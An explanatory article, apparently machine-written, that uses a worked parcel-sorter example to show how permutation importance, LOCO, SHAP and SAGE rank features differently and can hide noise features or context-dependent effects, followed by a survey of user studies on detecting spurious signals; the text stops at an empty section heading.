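# Why a global feature ranking can hide noise features and effects that depend on context

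## What does a global feature ranking measure?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes facts about a case, such as the temperature, the season and the day of the week, and returns an output, such as the number of bicycles that people in a city will rent that day. Each input variable is a *feature*, and the quantity that the model should predict is the *target*. Some models are easy to interpret, such as a linear regression, whose output is a weighted sum of the features with weights that anyone can look up. Neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, are harder to interpret. Interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, is the study of how such models use their inputs.

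*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) sorts interpretation methods by scope. A *local explanation* concerns a single prediction, such as why the model forecast 4,000 rentals for a particular Tuesday. A *global explanation* concerns the model's average behaviour over a whole dataset. Feature rankings are global explanations that give each feature one importance score and sort the features from highest to lowest, usually in a bar chart. Importance differs from what the paper calls a feature's effect, which is how the prediction changes with the feature's value. If temperature tops the ranking, a reader can't tell from it whether warm days bring more rentals or fewer.

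"Importance" has several definitions, and they can rank the same features differently. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who trains a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features. The model explains about 90% of the variance in rentals on days not used for training. She ranks the features with two standard scores, permutation importance and LOCO. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six, but in different positions. She can't decide which feature matters most until she knows what each score measures, which is easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

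### A parcel sorter

Take a made-up model that sorts parcels in a depot using four features. The weight $W$ is −1 for a light parcel and +1 for a heavy one. The size $S$ is −1 for small and +1 for large. The mode $M$ is 1 when the depot is loading a truck and 0 when it is unloading one. The outer colour $C$ is −1 or +1, say brown or white. The four vary independently and both values of each are equally likely, so all sixteen combinations are equally common. The sorter computes the score

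$$f = M\cdot W + (1-M)\cdot S.$$

During loading the score equals the weight, and during unloading it equals the size. The formula does not include colour. The score is always −1 or +1, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. We first assume the target equals $f$, so the sorter never makes a mistake.

*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction to test importance scores. Its model takes three independent, normally distributed features and returns the first when the third is positive and the second otherwise.

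### Shuffling and refitting

Permutation importance goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. Analysts shuffle one column of a dataset, such as weight, so that each parcel receives another parcel's weight but keeps its own size, mode and colour. They then run the trained model again, without retraining it, and record how much the results change. Because the outcome of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, they repeat it several times and average.

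"How much has changed" can mean two things. Wang and colleagues compare the model's new output with its old output. With squared differences, and writing $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ for all the others, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}) - f(X)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. For the sorter's weight the calculation runs as follows. During unloading, a new weight makes no difference. During loading, the replacement equals the original weight half the time, and otherwise it flips the output from −1 to +1 or back, a squared change of 4. That is 2 on average during loading and 0 during unloading, so the score over all parcels is 1. Size scores 1 by the same reasoning. Shuffling the mode switches it for half the parcels. The switch matters only if weight and size differ, which is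 true of half of those, and then the squared change is again 4. So the mode also scores ½ · ½ · 4 = 1. Colour scores 0.

The other version compares errors. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for the statistical language R, define the score as

$$\mathrm{PI}^{\text{error}}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right],$$

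where $Y$ is the target and $L$ is a loss, meaning a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. For a sorter that never errs, the two versions give the same numbers. They come apart once the model is wrong. Suppose that parcels really ought to go by weight alone, $Y = W$, and the depot runs the same sorter anyway. Shuffling the size changes the output exactly as much as before, so the output version still gives size a 1. But size was no help in the first place. The sorter's mean squared error is 1 before the shuffle and 1 after it, and the error version gives size a 0. One version measures how much the model uses a feature, the other how much the model's accuracy depends on it. The literature calls both of them permutation importance, so a reader of a bar chart should check which one it is.

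Shuffling takes little compute because it needs only one trained model. But when features depend on one another, it creates cases that may never occur. Conditional permutation importance is designed to avoid this by drawing the replacement from values that are plausible given the case's other features.

A shuffled feature is a nasty surprise for a model that has learned to rely on it. A model that had never had the feature might have coped rather well. LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature), measures the loss in that situation. Lei and colleagues proposed it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016): remove the feature from the data, fit a new model on what remains, and see how much larger the prediction error becomes. In a formula,

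$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right],$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the best model that does without feature $j$.

For the sorter whose target is $f$, the best model without weight still gets every unloading case right. During loading, its best prediction is 0, halfway between the two equally likely answers, which gives a squared error of 1. The average squared error over all parcels is therefore 0.5. Removing size instead gives 0.5 for the same reason. Without the mode, the best prediction is the midpoint of weight and size, $(W+S)/2$, which is correct when the two agree and off by 1 when they differ, so the average is again 0.5. Removing colour adds no error.

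Each LOCO score is half the permutation score because shuffling compares the output with the output for another randomly drawn value of the feature, while LOCO compares it with the average output over such draws. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice that between one draw and the average. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves the general result that, for squared error and the best possible models, LOCO is half of conditional permutation importance. This applies to the ordinary permutation scores in the sorter because its features are independent, which makes conditional and ordinary shuffling the same.

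Researchers disagree about whether the two scores are the same thing on different scales. Christoph Molnar's 2025 textbook, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote, treats them as different in kind because shuffling concerns a single model, while refitting involves the learning algorithm and several models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had already distinguished the two in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), using "model reliance" for a fixed model and "algorithm reliance" for the comparison with models that lack the feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that any fitted model stands in for the real relationship in the data, and that conditional shuffling and refitting are two ways of estimating one property of that relationship.

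For a near-perfect model they have a point, as the sorter's halved scores illustrate. The point does not apply to the depot where parcels should be sorted by weight alone. A model trained for that target would ignore size, so comparing models trained with and without size gives size a LOCO score of 0. But the sorter running in the depot uses size for half its parcels. Someone auditing that sorter needs a score for the fixed model, while someone deciding which sensors to buy needs LOCO. Burk and colleagues therefore distinguish three objects that an importance score can describe: a single fitted model, a learning algorithm that produces different models from different samples, and the process that generates the data. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) similarly distinguishes importance in the population from importance to a given model.

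LOCO can understate the importance of features that duplicate each other. If the depot installs two identical scales, the model can do without either one, so both readings get a LOCO score of zero, even though the sorter would fail half its work without any scale. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, such a score may be useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a blood marker is strictly necessary once the other markers are known. But it would be badly misleading to conclude from the zero that weight is unimportant in general.

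### Shapley values

Both scores so far take away one feature while all the others stay in place. A different approach starts from nothing, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the change that it brings. The credit then depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. The idea comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 studied how to share a payout fairly among players who earn it together. Let $v(A)$ be the payout that a group $A$ can earn alone, and let there be $d$ players in all. The *Shapley value* of player $j$ is

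$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(A\cup\{j\}) - v(A)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of all players and $|A|$ is the number of players in $A$. The bracket is what $j$ adds when the members of $A$ are already there. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those members come before $j$.

The formula is attractive because it is the only one that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the whole payout. Players who always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a player who never contributes anything must get nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of their shares in the two games. These requirements don't specify which game to use, though, and in machine learning the choice of game determines what the scores mean.

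Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose a game about a single prediction and named the result SHAP. The players are the features of one case $x$. The payout of a group is the output one would expect from the model knowing only those features' values, $v_x(A) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_A = x_A]$. With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the actual prediction. The SHAP values $\phi_j(x)$ divide the difference between the two:

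$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sum_j \phi_j(x).$$

A heavy parcel during loading has a score of +1, and the average score is 0, so its four SHAP values add up to 1. Each value can be positive or negative. The values are a local explanation, so each parcel has its own four.

To turn local values into a ranking, the common practice is to average their sizes over the $n$ cases of a dataset:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j\left(x^{(i)}\right)\right|.$$

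The average must use absolute values because, with SHAP as defined above, each feature's signed values average to exactly zero over the population. This happens because the expected outputs given any group of features average back to the overall mean. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a fast, exact algorithm for models built from decision trees that made these averages practical for large datasets. They drew a bar chart of the averages for a model of mortality risk in 14,407 people, and noted that each bar combines how large an effect is with how often it occurs.

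Mean absolute SHAP is measured on the scale of the model's output, and its calculation doesn't use the target. In the depot that should sort by weight, the size column would therefore keep its full score, as it did under the output version of permutation importance.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, wanted Shapley values that measure predictive power instead, and called their method SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). For each group of features $A$ they define a restricted model, $f_A(x_A) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_A = x_A]$, which gives the model's expected output when it has access to that group alone. The payout is the reduction in loss compared with predicting the average for everyone:

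$$v(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_A(X_A))\right].$$

SAGE scores are the Shapley values of this game and add up to the model's total predictive power. Covert and colleagues show that each feature's score also equals the average, across cases, of its SHAP values for the model's loss rather than its output.

In the sorter, with squared error and the target again equal to $f$, predicting 0 for every parcel has a loss of 1, and knowing all the features removes all of it. Weight alone removes 0.25, and so does size alone. The mode alone removes nothing, because someone who knows only that the depot is loading doesn't know whether the parcel is heavy. Any two of these three features together remove 0.5. Colour never adds anything, so the six orders of the other three are enough. Weight adds 0.25 when it comes first (two orders), 0.25 when it comes second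 after size, 0.5 when it comes second after the mode, and 0.5 when it comes last (two orders). Its average is 0.375, and so is size's. The mode adds 0 in two orders, 0.25 in two and 0.5 in two, for an average of 0.25. The three averages add up to 1, the loss that all the features remove together.

Weight's 0.375 is a weighted average of differences that are each 0.25 or 0.5, so it doesn't equal the loss that results from removing weight in any particular situation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman object to Shapley-based scores in general because such complicated weighted combinations don't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. SAGE does handle the two identical scales better than LOCO, since they share the credit equally and neither drops to zero.

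Covert and colleagues tested how much this matters on five datasets. For each dataset, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of the features and measured how well a subset's summed scores correlated with the retrained model's performance. All the methods did well on bank marketing data, with correlations of 0.99 for SAGE and permutation importance and 0.98 for LOCO (under its older name, feature ablation). On images of handwritten digits, where the features are pixels and no single pixel is indispensable, LOCO's correlation fell to −0.45 while SAGE's was 0.49. These results are clear evidence against LOCO for data with many redundant features, but weak evidence against permutation importance, which also reached 0.49 on the digits and did very slightly better than SAGE on a credit dataset.

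All of these scores remain in use. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes LOCO, conditional permutation importance and the Shapley value as the building blocks of many newer methods, and the package of Burk and colleagues offers permutation importance, LOCO and two forms of SAGE. In practice, the main difference between the scores is often how much computation they need. LOCO needs an extra fit for every feature. SAGE involves all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, over a thousand for ten features and about a million for twenty, so software estimates it by sampling random feature orders. Even so, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study, ran SAGE with 10 features but dropped it with 50 because it needed too much computation. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), errors in the restricted models also carry over into the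 scores, and for SAGE they enter through every possible subset.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains one prediction at a time and does not produce a global ranking. LIME generates many altered versions of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and the original model $f$ near the case $x$, the weights $\pi_x$ define "near", and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity.

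### Reading the sorter's ranking

Here are the parcel sorter's global scores, each with the question it is used to answer. The mean absolute SHAP values come from applying the same averaging over orders to the sorter's output for each parcel.

| Score | Weight | Size | Mode | Colour | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (squared change in output) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | How far does this model's output move if the feature takes a random value? |
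| LOCO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How much accuracy would the best model lose without the feature? |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | How much of a typical prediction's distance from the average goes to the feature? |
| SAGE | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | What is the feature's share of the model's predictive power? |

The mode ties for first place in two rows and comes third in the other two, although the sorter is the same in all four. Shuffling and refitting measure the mode's value when weight and size are already known, and in that case it is as useful as they are. The Shapley-based scores also include the orders in which the mode is added first, when it is worthless. Rankings of real models can disagree for the same reason, as they may in the bicycle example, and a disagreement of this kind is not evidence that either score is wrong.

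A reader can tell from the permutation row alone that the sorter uses weight, size and mode, and that weight and size matter equally over the whole stream of parcels. They can also tell that the sorter does not use colour for any parcel, because an average of squared changes is zero only if every change is zero.

No parcel's score depends on both its weight and its size, but the same reader would probably picture a machine that combines all three inputs for every parcel. The reader couldn't detect the mistake from the permutation or LOCO scores, because a machine of that kind can have the same ones. An additive sorter that codes the mode as −1 or +1, adds it to weight and size, and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ has permutation scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and LOCO scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These match the original's scores, even though weight in the original scores 2 during loading and 0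 during unloading. Wang and colleagues show more generally that different patterns of local importance can share one population average. SAGE happens to distinguish these two machines, since it gives the additive one 0.5 for each of the three features, but a reader would already have to know both models to interpret the difference.

The ranking also doesn't show whether the sorter uses the right inputs. Colour's score of zero matches what most people would say, that the colour of a parcel's wrapping shouldn't decide where it goes, but the score isn't based on that judgement. If an engineer had wired the colour sensor into the size input by mistake, colour would tie with weight at the top of the ranking, with a score of 1, and the bar chart would still look ordinary.

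## Does a ranking show that an input should not matter?

An engineer who saw colour tied with weight at the top of the miswired sorter's chart would check the sensor. Because she knows what a parcel depot is for, she would call colour "irrelevant", meaning that it should have no influence. But people also call a feature irrelevant when it has no influence or when it holds no information. An importance score provides different evidence about each of these three meanings.

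### Unused, noise, unwanted and legitimate features

In the original sorter, colour is *unused* because the formula leaves it out. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a paper on the different meanings of irrelevance in statistics and machine learning, calls this a global functional null. It holds when changing the feature alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Anyone with access to the model can check it without knowing the target or how common each kind of parcel is.

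Whether something is a *noise feature* depends on the data. A noise feature carries no information about the target, either alone or in any combination with other features. Raskutti and colleagues define two conditions that come close to this. Under the marginal condition, the target is statistically independent of the feature. Under the conditional one, the target is independent of the feature once all the other features are known. A feature can meet either condition, or even both, without being noise. The mode meets the marginal condition because it is uninformative on its own, but the sorter can't do its job without it. Each of the two identical scales meets the conditional one, and two identical mode switches would each meet both.

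A model may still use a noise feature. If the white parcels in a small training set happen to have slightly higher scores than the brown ones, the fitted model may give colour some weight, even though the pattern won't recur in new parcels. Statistical tests can help catch such chance patterns.

An *unwanted feature* is one that the model uses even though the people responsible think it should not. It may predict the target very well. If the sorter learns from the past decisions of depot workers who favoured a retailer that always ships in white, colour helps to predict those decisions. If the depot has instead asked its customers to wrap express parcels in white, colour helps just as much, but its use is *legitimate*.

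We can put numbers on the four cases by adding a colour term to the sorter, so that it computes $f + aC$ with $a = \sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$. Shuffling colour changes it for half the parcels and moves their scores by $2a$, so colour's permutation importance on the output is $½ · (2a)² = 0.36$.

| Colour is | Sorter computes | Target | Permutation importance (output) | Permutation importance (error) | LOCO |
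|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | $f$ | $f$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, fitted by accident | $f + 0.42C$ | $f$ | 0.36 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Predictive but unwanted | $f + 0.42C$ | $f + 0.42C$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Legitimate | $f + 0.42C$ | $f + 0.42C$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The error version gives the fitted noise a score of 0, as it did for size in the depot that should sort by weight alone. LOCO is negative because the best model without colour makes no errors, while this sorter has a mean squared error of 0.18. So a reader with several scores, calculated over the whole population, can distinguish between an unused feature, fitted noise and a useful predictor.

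Colour gets the same scores whether its use is unwanted or legitimate, and it would under any other importance measure. Every such measure is calculated from a model, a dataset and sometimes a target, and the two cases share all three. They differ only in the depot's policy on white wrapping, which isn't in the data. A reader can therefore use a ranking to see how much the model relies on an input, but has to judge separately whether it should.

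This remains true of carefully tested rankings. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examines rankings for models that predict how students will perform. Its ablation tests, which remove features from the model, show that the highly ranked features influence the predictions. The paper adds that this does not establish that those features cause the students' performance. Someone deciding what a school should change would need to know whether they do.

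Whether an input should matter also depends on the model's purpose. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) audits models built on a heavily reused American health survey. Two features containing information that exists only after a diagnosis account for the performance reported in earlier work. Without them, a simple, transparent model did as well as much more elaborate ones. Screening is for people who don't have a diagnosis yet, so a screening model should not use these features. They would be acceptable in a model that estimates how many of the survey's respondents have heart disease.

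People who agree that a feature should not matter may still disagree about what that requires. Raskutti and colleagues show that several definitions of fairness amount to different choices of what it means for a protected attribute, such as gender, to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires the model's predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, which is a much stronger demand than leaving it out of the formula. Suppose that three quarters of white parcels are heavy but only a quarter of brown ones. The original sorter still ignores colour, so colour's permutation importance on the output is still 0. But 62.5% of white parcels now get a positive score, against 37.5% of brown ones, which breaks the depot's rule if it requires both colours to get positive scores at the same rate.

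### When the unwanted feature ranks high

A ranking helps most when the unwanted feature is near the top, because readers look there first and are likely to notice a name that doesn't belong. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) describe a case from their audit of the first release of their dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems. On that release, a random forest sorted samples into three classes of water quality with 99.8% accuracy. To see how, they averaged absolute SHAP values over 9,476 test samples. Temperature came first, 36% ahead of a column for dissolved solids.

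Neji and colleagues knew that the temperature was that of the air, measured by a sensor above the water. They also knew that the quality label came from a threshold rule over eight columns, including temperature and dissolved solids, and that the model received all eight as inputs. The forest had mostly reconstructed this rule. A single decision tree with the same eight columns recovered the label with 99.5% accuracy. Without knowing how the data was produced, an outsider would probably see nothing wrong with the ranking, because temperature and dissolved solids sound like inputs that a model of water quality should use.

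Results on a revised release show that the near-perfect score meant little. On that release, the forest scored 0.976 on macro-F1, which averages over the classes and equals 1 for perfect classification, when training and test samples were drawn at random from the same period. It scored 0.341 when trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones.

The ranking was accurate, because the forest did depend on the columns at the top. But readers could recognise the problem only if they knew how the label had come about. Neji and colleagues report that the inputs of the original run included a column of attack labels, which ranked eighth. This was easier to catch, because readers who got as far as the eighth bar could be suspicious of the column's name without knowing much about water.

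### Colour in the middle of the ranking

Go back to the case where the target is $f$ and the depot wants colour to play no part. Compare two faulty sorters. One has the small colour term from before and computes $f + 0.42C$ for every parcel. The other ignores colour for almost all parcels but relies on it heavily for the 2% that carry a fragile flag. With $F = 1$ for these parcels and $F = 0$ for the rest, it computes

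$$f + 3\,F\cdot C.$$

The flag is independent of the other features. When an analyst shuffles the colours, half of the fragile parcels get the other colour, which changes their scores by 6. The squared change is 36 for those parcels and averages 18 over all fragile parcels. Since 2% of parcels are fragile, the average over all parcels is 0.02 · 18 = 0.36. Colour therefore has the same importance score here as in the sorter with the small colour term, and weight, size and mode each score 1 in both sorters.

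Suppose that parcels with a positive score go to belt A and the others to belt B. A term of ±0.42 cannot change the sign of a score of +1 or −1, so the sorter with the small colour term sends every parcel to the correct belt. A colour term of ±3 always outweighs the rest of the score, so colour alone determines the belt for fragile parcels, and half of them go to the wrong one.

| | Small colour term everywhere | Large colour term for fragile parcels |
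|---|---|---|
| Colour, permutation importance (output) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Weight, size and mode, permutation importance (output) | 1 each | 1 each |
| Fragile flag, permutation importance (output) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Colour, mean absolute SHAP | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest change in score from colour alone | 0.85 | 6 |
| Largest change from weight, size or mode alone | 2 | 2 |
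| Parcels on the wrong belt | none | 1% of all, half of fragile |

The fragile flag has a bar in the second sorter, but most people would expect a parcel sorter to treat fragile parcels differently, so the bar looks reassuring. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values is even worse, because it lacks the squaring that gives rare but large changes more weight in permutation importance. A large contribution in 2% of parcels nearly disappears in the average, and colour's bar is one-seventh as long in the sorter that does the damage as in the other. Weight's bar is 0.5 in both.

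The measure that Raskutti and colleagues attach to the global functional null does separate the two sorters. It is the largest change in output that one can produce by changing the feature alone:

$$R_j = \sup_{x_{-j} = x'_{-j}} \left|f(x) - f(x')\right|.$$

Colour scores 0.85 on this measure in one sorter and 6 in the other, while weight, size and mode each score 2 in both. Colour therefore ranks fourth in the first sorter and first in the second.

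Ranking inputs by their largest change would create other problems. It doesn't account for how often a change of that size occurs, and in a complicated model the largest change may come from a combination of inputs that no real case has. A change of 6 also doesn't show that the wrapping should not matter. If white wrapping meant that a fragile parcel contained glass, the depot might want the sorter to work exactly this way.

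The depot has ruled colour out, so in a hand-written formula any score above zero for colour is a violation, whatever its rank. In a trained network, almost every input has some influence, and a reader has to decide which small scores deserve attention. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) provide an example in which the right answer is known, in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* They trained a neural network to tell apart two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, they also made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks correlate with its kind, and left the background and the animal's rotation and bending unrelated to it.

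Because the researchers generated the images themselves, they could change one attribute at a time and record how much the network's output changed. The median change was 2.49 for the legs, 0.89 for colour, 0.67 for rotation, 0.61 for bending, 0.58 for block shape and 0.52 for the background. Block shape, a bias they had planted, ranks below rotation and bending, which had nothing to do with the kind of animal. A ranking by size omits the direction of the changes, which set block shape apart. A straight-line fit explained 31% of the variation in output that came with changes in shape, but less than 1% for rotation, bending and background, which shifted the output in either direction at random.

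### Do people make the judgement?

If readers have to judge for themselves whether an input should matter, they must notice that the model uses it and then count this against the model when the input should not matter. Researchers have tested whether readers do both, mostly with image classifiers.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, concentrate on the second part. They showed 59 participants photographs of people trespassing near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision on whether the situation was dangerous. Each photograph appeared beside five *concept images*, other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Features that the AI used would be the same in all five, while features it ignored would vary. The researchers manipulated four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and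 the background. The background had no bearing on danger because all the pictures came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially, although surroundings can be informative for train drivers.

In each of 128 trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. A good judge would give a lower rating when the background stayed the same, because this suggests that the AI relies on the background and might fail elsewhere. Participants had learned from an instruction video that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise other images.

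| Feature | Mean rating when the same in all concept images | Mean rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it kept to the three relevant features, and distance made the largest difference. Keeping to the same background made no statistically significant difference. An average could hide two groups with opposite views, so Müller and Klausing looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 participants (67.8%), the average ratings for same and varied backgrounds were within five points of each other. Fourteen preferred the same background and five preferred variation. When the AI seemed to disregard distance, participants on average rated it higher if it kept to the background, which is roughly the opposite of what they should have done, because an AI that uses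 the background in place of the distance has learned a shortcut.

Müller and Klausing suggest that, instead of asking what the AI was using, the participants may have asked the easier question of whether the background matters for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. If so, people can know that a feature is irrelevant and still judge a model no worse for using it. The study is limited because the AI was simulated, the pictures were still photographs, and the participants were not experts in railways or AI.

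Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants judged a sound model, and others judged one that relied on a *spurious signal*, an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A real example from the paper is a hip fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The explanations were saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a prediction; the training images that most influenced the prediction; and TCAV, which scores how sensitive a prediction is to concepts the user specifies, such as stripes, rather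 than ranking the input features. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals and left the other half "blinded".

On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median blinded participant gave the spurious model a 4 without an explanation and a 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations therefore lowered the rating, but only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for saliency maps and training images. People did best when they knew what to look for and had a tool that tested for it. Adebayo and colleagues also state that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

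The study found that saliency maps also tended to highlight a spurious signal in models that did not rely on it. Permutation importance measured on the model's output doesn't have this fault, because a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people can notice what a model uses. They asked 240 participants whether each of five attributes of the block animals was relevant or irrelevant to the network, and kept 192 participants after quality checks. One group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output. Another saw *counterfactuals*, series of images altered step by step in ways that changed the network's output. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, with the matching parts of example images highlighted.

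| Participants saw | Correct over all attributes | Correct on colour (planted bias) | Correct on background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would have given 50%. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also led some to suspect the background, which shifted slightly in the altered images. Overall, results with counterfactuals did not differ significantly from results with the plain grid. In pilot studies for the same project, the researchers asked participants whether a model was fit for use, but dropped the question because participants approved models they knew to be biased.

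Participants in these three studies saw concept images, saliency maps, influential training images, counterfactuals or sorted pictures, but none saw a feature ranking, which limits what one can infer about rankings. With a bar labelled "background", people wouldn't have to guess from a set of pictures what a network has picked up, so the poor results for concepts in the block animal study probably say little about rankings. The participants' leniency may be more likely to apply to rankings too. The railway participants had heard why too much similarity is a problem, and the pilot participants knew about the bias, but they still didn't mark the models down. However, people may object to a background when a label names it plainly, even if they don't object when they see it repeated in pictures.

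Some evidence comes from an experiment with named features in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023). In it, 350 participants judged whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction for that applicant towards "complete" or "late". These were local explanations, but they looked much like the charts that people use for rankings. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, which partly revealed gender because the list included women's colleges.

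The charts helped people recognise the unfairness when one of the bars was gender, but had no significant effect on whether people thought the model fair when the bar was university. A reader has to connect "university" with women's colleges before they can object to it. People who saw the charts approved fewer women in both conditions, even though the charts had made them more aware of the bias in the gender condition. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people to rationalise an unfair prediction. In the university condition, when the researchers then told participants that the model was biased, those who also had the charts recognised the unfairness more often and approved more of the disadvantaged applicants.

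A small survey by Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, comes closest to testing importance scores directly. He gave 21 participants SHAP and LIME explanations of a model trained on Californian house prices and asked them, among other things, to name the three most important features and report any errors in the data or the model. Each participant worked with both a clean and a faulty version of the data. In the faulty version, he replaced the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000. He also swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. With the labels swapped, a house's north–south position appeared to matter a great deal and its east–west position hardly at all, which should seem odd to anyone.

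Two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. Yet participants were generally confident in the model and found the explanations plausible. Weber suspects that experienced users mainly use such tools to confirm suspicions they already have, which would fit the better results of forewarned participants in the dog breed study. The sample was small, 14 of the 21 participants were computer science students, and the paper doesn't specify whether the SHAP plots covered the whole dataset or single houses. These results therefore can't establish a detection rate for global rankings, but they give no reason to assume that people will notice an odd feature name near the top of a chart.

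## Why can a noise feature score above zero?

Colour scored exactly zero in the original sorter because the formula leaves colour out. A model fitted to data rarely leaves a feature out entirely, so a noise feature usually has a short bar in the chart, and sometimes a long one. This can have several causes, and the remedy for one often does nothing for another.

### Chance patterns in the training data

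Suppose the depot has records of 100 parcels, half of them white, each with a score equal to $f$ plus a random measurement error with variance 1. It fits the model $f + aC$ by least squares, which means choosing the $a$ that minimises the squared error on these parcels. Colour is a noise feature, so the ideal $a$ is 0, but chance differences between the white and brown parcels will typically make the fitted $a$ about 0.1 or −0.1.

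The error version of colour's permutation importance now depends on whether the analyst shuffles training parcels or new ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that on the training data of a linear model fitted by least squares, this score averages twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. With $a = 0.1$, that is 0.02. On new parcels the score averages 0, as it did for the sorter that had fitted colour by accident, because the real colour predicts no better than a random one. The output version gives 0.02 on both sets.

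A single coefficient can fit little of the chance variation in the training data, but a deep decision tree can make a separate prediction for almost every training case. Scores computed on the training data can therefore be badly inflated for such trees. Random forests can avoid this problem because each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases. The standard permutation score for forests shuffles a feature's values only among the cases that a tree was not trained on, called its out-of-bag cases.

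On held-out data, a noise feature's score is zero only on average. In any one test set, the real colours will fit slightly better or worse than shuffled ones by chance, so roughly half of all noise features will score above zero, or about 20 in a chart of 40.

### Features with many values

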